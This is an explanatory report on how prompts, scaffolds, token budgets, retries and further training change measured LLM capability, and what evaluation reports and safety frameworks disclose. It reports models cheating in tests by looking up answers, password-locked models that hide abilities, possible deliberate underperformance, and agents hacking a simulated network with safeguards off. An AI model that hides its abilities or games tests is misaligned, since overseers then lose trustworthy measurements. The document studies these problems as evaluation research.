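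Flash Lite started behind Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. Its improvement is too large to be luck, but it leads Muse Spark by only about six puzzles, and Lesort and colleagues used the test puzzles to pick the best optimizer for each model. That lead could therefore disappear on new puzzles.

When Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen played up to ten moves against a chess engine, the optimized prompts that had helped them solve more puzzles did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves. A score from a tuned prompt may fairly measure performance on the benchmark task but be a poor guide to performance in a slightly different use.

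### One prompt, many prompts or the best prompt

Aali and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results show how much the choice of prompt affects a ranking. The table gives each model's accuracy with two common prompts, its average over the five methods and its best score:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Average of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
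| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 66.2 | 58.0 | 68.6 |

The models rank in a different order in each column. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as Qwen3 4B's one-question lead over Llama in the last column, but Qwen3 4B trails the top model by 12 to 32 points, depending on the column.

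A common prompt shows which model does best when everyone gives the same instructions. HELM's designers preferred simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need special wording. Using one prompt also makes tests cheap and easy to repeat. But a common prompt can suit some models better than others, as HELM's suited o3 Mini. The prompt that helped Flash Lite most at chess lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. But Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven others, so some tuned prompts are reasonable common ones.

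A model's average score over many prompts is closer than its best score to what people get when they write their own prompts. On one set of simple language tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models built on Meta's LLaMA matched models built on Google's older T5 when each used its best instruction. The LLaMA-based models did worse on average because they failed almost completely with many of the wordings. Those failures matter to a company whose customers type their own instructions, but not to one that uses a single tested prompt.

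The average also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Three of the five methods in the table ask for reasoning. Without the two optimized methods, Qwen3 4B's average would fall from 58.0% to 50.9%, while o3 Mini's would barely change.

**Comparing models with the best prompt for each** is useful to a company that will choose one model and tune a prompt for it. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that such companies should optimize the prompt for every candidate before comparing them. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight datasets, including business tasks such as extracting data from delivery notes. They measured how much optimization changed the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau averaged only 0.23 between the rankings before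 optimization and those with optimized instructions.

That figure overstates how much optimization changes the order of models that truly differ. On GSM8K, the five models started within 4.3 points of each other, or 13 of the 300 test questions, so retesting with the same prompt could also have changed their order. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, and on one dataset the test questions included those used for tuning.

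In one of their GSM8K examples, optimization only fixed an extraction error like those Cheng and colleagues found. The model correctly concluded that Tom "has 91 trees left after 10 years", but the harness extracted the last number, 10, as the answer. The optimizer's new prompt fixed this because it instructed the model to highlight its final answer at the end.

For a company, though, a formatting problem may matter as much as a wrong answer. On the delivery notes, one model scored 24.6% with the original prompt and 73.1% with the optimized one. In the example Sadjoli and colleagues show, it had filled fields with "null" instead of the data. A business that ruled the model out on its first score would have missed that a new prompt could largely fix the problem.

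Comparing models on their best prompts is fair only if each gets a similar prompt search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Contributors can choose their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the rankings noticeably. A ranking that mixes best and default prompts can't be used to answer any of the questions above, because it partly measures how much effort each contributor put into the prompt.

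Giving each model the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair search either, because an optimizer may suit one model better than another. In the chess tests, SIMBA, another DSPy optimizer, gave Flash Lite its largest gain but left Luna's prompt unchanged. Trying several optimizers reduces this problem, but the evaluator then needs new questions to score the winner.

How much the choice of prompt affects a ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that one small change to the prompt altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure may overstate the effect, because it counts even a single swap between two nearly equal models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on several versions of its prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242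 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle often moved several places, but the strong and weak groups remained separate.

This also helps explain why Hua and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.50 between rankings on GPQA Diamond when they compared four open models of similar size. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they added three generally stronger commercial models.

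## Capability that prompting alone does not reveal

A better prompt changes only the text a model reads. Evaluators can also let the model run programs, work longer or retry after a failure, or they can train it further. Any of these changes can enable the model to solve a task it previously failed. They matter most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent works inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps a record of the work.

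Suppose an evaluator asks a model why a program crashes. If the model can reply only once, it has to work out the cause by reading the code. With a scaffold, it can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. Given the same instructions both times, a model could easily fail the first test and pass the second.

Giving a model a tool doesn't always improve its performance, even on a task the tool seems made for. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, but it showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could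 use the translation system.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. To compare enhancements that help with different tasks, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and an enhancement raises its score to $p^*$. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute $C'$ to reach $p^*$, the compute-equivalent gain is

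$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They looked through published results for small models that used an enhancement and beat larger models without it. Two of their estimates concern techniques described earlier:

- **Few-shot prompting:** on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 175/6.7 = 26 times the compute. On two other benchmarks, the gain was only about 2.
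- **Chain of thought:** on GSM8K, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved more from examples with reasoning than it did from growing to 540 billion parameters, which gives 540/62, or about 9.

Davidson and colleagues treat 26 as a lower bound on the gain because the small model beat the large one. However, their definition assumes that developers use training compute as efficiently as possible. By later standards, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 on far too little text for its size. A smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same score with less compute, so the true gain may be below 26.

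Both estimates are also out of date. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought on the more recent models they checked, and asking a reasoning model for chain of thought probably gives a gain of a factor close to 1, which means almost no improvement. The measure also can't be applied when a model can't do a task at all without the enhancement. For example, no amount of extra training would let a language model operate laboratory equipment it isn't connected to.

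The low cost of these enhancements may matter longer than the gains. Further training for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and prompting needed no training. Many people who could never build a leading model can therefore afford to improve one.

### Further training compared with better scaffolds

In 2024, METR measured how much of an agent's ability came from training and how much from the scaffold. It built a series of agents on GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, writing a small web service and answering science questions with access to the web. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task. The table shows three of the agents, with 95% confidence intervals:

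| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training of the base model produced the gain from the first row to the second, which was 26 points before rounding. METR's work added the other 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. That work included better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Only the 8 points measure what an outside evaluator added to a model its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Even that gain didn't come purely from prompts and scaffolds, because METR had trained the second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings.

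The 26-point figure may be too high because METR spent only a day or two writing examples for the base model, which needed them more than the others did. A better prompt might have raised its 5% score. A determined developer could gain more than 8 points, since METR lacked full access to the model and left out many known techniques.

A scaffold can also lower a score. With the same model, two ready-made scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds.

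An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows that a scaffold may supply most of the ability. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, to look for nine flaws planted in a program. The scaffold included rules that search code for suspicious patterns, a hand-written collection of attacks and a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs. The whole system found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the model found none when it had to make the program crash and two when it only had to cite the right line of code.

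The score of nine out of nine fairly measures what the system could do to that program. Attributing it to the model would be a mistake, because someone who obtained only the model would have very little of the ability. An evaluator can check for this by putting a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly falls, most of the ability comes from the scaffold.

### Larger token budgets

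Every step an agent takes uses tokens, and evaluators usually set a limit to control the cost. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise found that, until recently, extra tokens rarely changed results because models got stuck or lost track of what they had done.

Newer models make better use of it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave all of them the same simple scaffold, which summarized earlier work when the record became too long. The table compares the budget that evaluators commonly use with a larger one:

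| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
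| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench scores hardly improved with over 600 times as many tokens, so a larger budget doesn't help with everything.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small for a different reason. The budgets commonly used on them are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who used 1 million tokens to save money would therefore underestimate the models considerably.

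A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. If the budget is low, it cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the agent is making progress. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, implies a steeper rise. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

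The token budget has a large effect on estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. AISI defines a model's 80% time horizon as how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has an 80% chance of finishing. For the leading models on AISI's hacking exercises, this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If a time horizon appeared to double every five months, a 60% steeper trend would mean it doubled about every three months.

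More tokens also give an agent more opportunities to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it looked up the fixes in Sun and colleagues' programming tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator has to check that the extra successes at a high token budget did not come from cheating before counting them as ability.

### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers in a run. On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This raised scores by between 6 points (on FrontierMath) and 17 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first answer.

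Some improvement is inevitable under this rule. If a model has probability $p$ of being right on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. This helps only if the user can recognize the right answer. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone who gets ten different answers to a question about ancient history has no such test, and is hardly better off than with one answer.

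McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct in half of the runs. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The 9.3-point gain also depends on an answer key, because the researchers used one to find the right answer among all those the model gave. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct solutions.

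Repeated attempts are a reasonable part of a hacking test because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. In a knowledge test, a majority vote like that of Wang and colleagues would be a fairer use of the extra tokens, since it needs no answer key.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Evaluators normally don't know the best score a model could get, so they can't tell how close their methods have come to it. Researchers have measured this gap by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

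Further training on a few good solutions often restored the ability completely. Training on one kind of task could also restore other hidden abilities, including some locked with a different password. This training changed the model's weights, so the result doesn't show that the same solutions would have worked as examples in a prompt.

*The Elicitation Game* compared prompts with further training more directly. Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models and a second type that they had designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the hidden ability of both types. On a programming task, only further training recovered it from the more resistant type. This may be because a program has to be right from beginning to end, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

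An evaluator who relies on examples in a prompt could therefore succeed on a question-and-answer test but miss a model's ability to do longer work. Further training works best with good solutions to learn from, but evaluators may be unable to write them if the model is more capable than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts, often worked in such cases, though less reliably.

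These experiments may make recovery look easier than it is, since the researchers knew that the complete ability was present. A model might also underperform deliberately, and weak results from several methods would then be less reassuring than they seem.

### The conditions of a hacking test

An AISI test published in December 2026 shows how much an agent's score depends on conditions outside the prompt. In the test, called Zero Energy, a model has to break into a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the hardest the institute has built for this purpose, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

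GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve out of 12 is strong evidence of a reliable ability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would manage it about once in 20 tries. But the evidence applies to these conditions:

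| Condition | In the test | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | The public version might refuse or be blocked |
| Defenders | Nobody watching the network | A security team might notice the attack and stop it |
| Starting access | More than intended, because of a set-up error | The model would have to gain that access itself |
| Cost | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | A limit of $100 would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs |

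The defenders and the starting access are part of the task ($b$ in the earlier definition), while the safeguards and the budget are part of the configuration ($c$). A reader needs to know all four to interpret the success rate.

AISI turned the safeguards off to measure the model's ability, and it states that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Turning them off is the right choice for estimating what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections. To estimate the risk from ordinary customers, the evaluator would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on.

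The extra starting access is harder to justify because it was unintentional. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls it a head start. Unless the test is repeated on a corrected network, we can't tell how often the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

A more familiar limitation is that AISI's earlier networks also lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that can try one approach after another without consequences may do much worse when a failed attempt reveals its presence.

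Money was not much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost more than three times as much. The median is the better guide for planning, because an attacker can't know in advance which run will be quick.

### From a low score to a safety claim

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures raise the opposite question of when a low score can support a claim that a model is safe. The usual argument is that if a model scored low on a test of a dangerous ability, and the evaluators made an adequate effort to elicit that ability, then the model's ability is low. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and in 2024 AISI published a template for writing one about hacking.

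The elicitation gap makes the second premise precise. Let $T$ be the score at which the ability would become dangerous. The argument works only if the measured score plus the gap stays below it:

$$S(m,c_0,b)+G_C(m,b)<T$$

The evaluator can measure $S$ but also has to show that $G_C$ is small. Failing to find a better configuration doesn't prove that none exists.

The conclusion can easily change with the budget. Suppose a developer decides to add protections once a model can do hacking tasks that take a person 8 hours. AISI's time horizon for the leading models is about 2 hours at the smaller budget, which would seem comfortably below that limit, but 14 hours at the larger budget, which is well above it.

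One way to test the second premise is to see whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the full budget with the score at half of it:

$$g=\frac{y(\text{full})-y(\text{half})}{\log_{10}2}$$

The quantity $g$ estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in token budget would add to a model's score if the trend continued. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, $g$ is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues take a value below 1 to mean that little growth remains. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even this very large budget didn't establish their best scores.

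A flat curve is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has reached the limit of its ability. A poor scaffold can also produce a flat curve, by leaving the agent stuck in the same place however many tokens it has. Evaluators therefore also need to read the records of failed runs to find out why they failed.

That can take longer than a developer allows. In 2024, METR had access to OpenAI's o1 for about ten days. Many of the model's failures looked fixable, and a small amount of work on the scaffold had already improved performance substantially. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In such a case the first premise may be true, but the argument fails because the evaluators haven't established the second.

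Davidson and colleagues suggest adding protections before a model's measured ability reaches the dangerous level. This safety buffer allows for improvements that someone might discover after release. Its size is hard to choose. METR's scaffolds added 8 points to GPT-4 in 2024, which would suggest a small buffer, but AISI's larger budget multiplied the time horizon by seven. A buffer based on METR's result could have been far too small for the models of 2026.

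### What safety frameworks promise

Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find any. Some include specific commitments about elicitation. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework called for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds, to approximate what an adversary could get out of it. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and for considering the scaffolds, further training and expert prompts available to a realistic attacker.

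These commitments set roughly the right standard, but they leave the company to decide when it has met that standard. An outsider cannot tell from either phrase how many tokens, how many weeks of work or what kind of further training would be enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Median scores were 17% for analyzing and evaluating risks and 21% for treating them, which includes monitoring models against thresholds set in advance.

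Those grades cover much more than elicitation, including what companies have committed to in writing, so a company could test its models thoroughly and still get a low grade. Stelling and colleagues' criticism of the wording is more relevant. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and an outsider can't check whether a company has kept a promise worded that way.

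Vague wording may also weaken the law. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A commitment to "adequate elicitation" would be very hard to enforce without a definition of "adequate".

### How much elicitation is realistic

Developers could reply that unlimited elicitation exaggerates the danger. A specialist team with months to work, full access to a model's weights and 50 million tokens per task may get results that hardly any real user could. A company that had to treat every such result as a risk from ordinary customers might restrict a useful model needlessly.

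The reply is right about an unlimited maximum, but it doesn't justify a small test budget. The evaluator needs to choose the allowed configurations, $C$, to match the people the safety claim is about. For ordinary customers, $C$ would include the public version of the model with its safeguards, common tools and a modest budget. For a criminal group that has stolen the weights, it would include training the model further and running it without safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that low-budget scores are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and high-budget scores about misuse by well-resourced attackers.

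The runs on Zero Energy were cheap enough that cost would exclude very few attackers. The need for expertise could exclude more, since specialists had to build the system, or scaffold, around Riegler and colleagues' small model. But once someone publishes a scaffold, other people can use it without knowing how to build one.

A realistic limit also has to stay realistic for as long as people will use the model. Prices per token fall and scaffolds improve, so a hobbyist may be able to afford in two years a configuration that only a laboratory can afford today. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards when that happens, but one that has released the weights can't recall the copies, so its test before release has to allow for better elicitation than anyone can yet manage.

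## What an evaluation report should say about its prompts

Readers need to know which configurations evaluators used, even if those were well chosen. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or the prompt, or whether two scores are comparable. In several published comparisons, a different prompt or answer format changed which model or method scored best.

### Comparisons that depended on the prompt

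In *LogicDiff*, Aman (2026) tested a new way of generating text with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a fixed number of steps, rather than writing from left to right as most language models do. By default, it fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Aman argues that this leaves words such as "therefore" until late, after the model has filled in the numbers around them. LogicDiff adds a small classifier that predicts the role of each blank, so that the model fills in premises first, then connecting words, then derived values and conclusions.

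LogicDiff raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.0% to 60.7% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight worked examples, the model scored 70.0% with or without LogicDiff. Someone who saw only the first result would think the method had nearly tripled the model's ability, but a developer who already uses examples would gain nothing from it.

Aman concludes that the examples solve the same ordering problem as LogicDiff. That may be right, but the examples weren't the only difference between the two tests:

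| | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 22.0% → 60.7% | Not reported |
| Eight examples | Not reported | 70.0% → 70.0% |

Both tests used 256 steps, so the model filled in one blank per step in the first and two in the second. LogicDiff scored 60.7% under the 256-token limit, so the limit can't have made the problems impossible, but it may have hurt the default method more. Results for the two empty cells would separate the effect of the examples from that of the limit.

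The 70.0% figure is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the default method's score with eight examples as about 78%. If that is the right baseline, LogicDiff lowered the score by 8 points. Aman also found that the default method, when given examples, solved 29 of 30 problems it had failed without them. If those 30 were typical of the failures, the overall score with examples should have been well above 70%, but Aman doesn't explain how they were chosen.

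Two cases from 2023 show the same difficulty in comparisons between models. When Google announced Gemini Ultra that December, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for GPT-4. For Gemini, Google had generated 32 chains of thought per question and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five examples. Google's technical report also gave the scores under matching conditions:

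| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini led by about 3 points with one method and trailed by about 3 with the other. Either result could be useful, but the announcement's comparison mixed the two methods.

Earlier that year, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, looked into why Meta's LLaMA-65B scored lower on its leaderboard than Meta had reported. It compared three evaluation harnesses, each using five examples. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% on MMLU with the benchmark's original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness behind the leaderboard. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7% in the same order, so it led only on the leaderboard's harness. The prompts differed slightly in wording, and the harnesses chose the model's answer in different ways. The original code compared the probabilities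 of the four option letters, while the leaderboard's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. A reader can't tell from a label such as "MMLU, 5-shot" which of these methods produced the score.

The answer format can also affect a judgment about safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of whether models can troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Only the second result suggests that o3 was clearly better than o1 at this task. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report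 came out, so OpenAI couldn't have known that its format would differ, but readers still needed to know which format it had used.

These are individual cases, and people tend to write about the striking ones. But rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks in the HELM experiments, which suggests that such changes aren't rare when models have similar scores.

### How often published papers give the details

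Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academic papers disclose their settings, in an audit first published in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303 records. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. For 4,766 of these, the researchers could obtain the full text in a form the model could read.

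| Detail | Where | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | Full text | 71.9% |
| Reasoning on or off, for reasoning models | Full text | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Reasoning on or off, for reasoning models | Abstract | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) |
| Date of the tests | Full text | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | Full text | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied | Full text | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

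The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper could count as disclosing its strategy without printing the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 49.1% gave the exact prompt. The abstract figure, on the other hand, is a harsh measure. An abstract has little room for settings, and a reader who wants them can look in the paper. The full-text figure of 21.2% is therefore more informative. (The two figures also cover different models. The abstract count leaves out GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

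Few papers report all the applicable settings, but the share that do rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the first months of 2026.

Missing test dates made the audit itself less precise. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how far the models in each paper trailed the best model available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For papers without a test date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. This gave a median gap of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year's delay. Including the test date in each paper would have removed most of this uncertainty.

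### What the audit can and can't establish

The audit relies on a DeepSeek model to read the papers, and the model makes mistakes. The researchers corrected for these mistakes in one result, the share of abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the specific models tested. Two people labeled a sample of papers, and the researchers settled disagreements between them with a language model's help, which left 231 papers for comparison. The DeepSeek model had identified about 75% of the abstracts with general claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

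Knowing these two error rates makes it possible to work back from the share the model flagged, $r$, to an estimate of the true share. In simplified form,

$$\text{true share}\approx\frac{r-0.05}{0.75-0.05}$$

The model flagged about 42% of abstracts, which gives 0.37/0.70, or 53%. Gringras and Salahshoor's more detailed calculation gives 52.5%. The result would have been 50.2% using only one person's labels as the standard, or 58.6% using only the other's.

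They did not correct the disclosure rates in this way. If the model missed a sentence about reasoning settings in some papers, the true rate is above 21.2%. Their 95% confidence interval of 17.9 to 24.9% accounts for the limited number of papers but not for reading errors.

The papers with full text aren't a random sample either. Half of them are about medicine, compared with 28% of the rest, and medical papers gave a test date more often than coding papers (28% against 5%). The search also missed papers whose titles didn't name a model or use a term such as "LLM". A check on two broad topics suggested that the search found about 60% of the relevant papers.

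Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with other settings or newer models. A paper that doesn't report its reasoning setting may have used a sensible one and reached the right conclusion. But readers can't check, and the LogicDiff and Gemini cases show that changing the settings can reverse a conclusion.

### What the standards require

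Several groups have proposed rules for what evaluators should report. One is VERSIO-AI, Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist for academic papers. They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, or what the result is meant to represent (such as the best available AI or one cheaper model). They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. But a separate specification for the same checklist bases rejection on the model version and the test date, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules.

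The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Following it is voluntary, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft with guidance for outside evaluators, which still cited the initial version.

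The network's guidance is most detailed on the search for a prompt. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including the settings they discarded. They should also divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. However, much of this advice is about keeping records, and a log of rejected prompts helps readers only if the evaluator publishes or at least summarizes it.

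STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for tests of chemical and biological abilities after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, most of which would suit other subjects too. The three sets of rules cover different details:

| Detail | VERSIO-AI | Network guidance | STREAM |
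|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the tests | Yes | Timestamps in logs | No separate criterion |
| Prompt | "Prompting strategy" | Prompt templates | Elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail" |
| Prompts tried and rejected | No separate item | Yes | Only results under alternative conditions |
| Scoring method | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Number of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
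| Safeguards on or off | No separate item | Yes | Yes |

VERSIO-AI has no item for scoring. This is a serious omission, because a faulty extraction rule can account for most of an apparent difference between prompts, as it did for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. A paper could complete all 13 items and readers would still be unable to detect the fault. STREAM is stronger here because it requires evaluators to report any change to the scoring or testing method that a benchmark's designers recommend, and to explain briefly why they made it.

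The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to law than the others. Developers don't have to sign it, but they can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

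The code's provision on elicitation is mainly about how developers run their tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The listed measures include training the model further and adapting the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the amount of computation allowed during a test. The network notes that the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A developer could hardly meet that requirement without recording the prompts and settings, but it is less specific than a list of what to record.

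### What developers' own reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts usually graded each test separately before all three researchers agreed on a result, and the researchers gave the companies a chance to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard.

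The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each card met at least partly, for the test it documented best:

| System card | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No card fully described elicitation for any test, included a sample question, or stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores on the virology test, but Google didn't. Only Google gave labeled confidence intervals. Each company could therefore improve its card by including the kinds of information another had already published.

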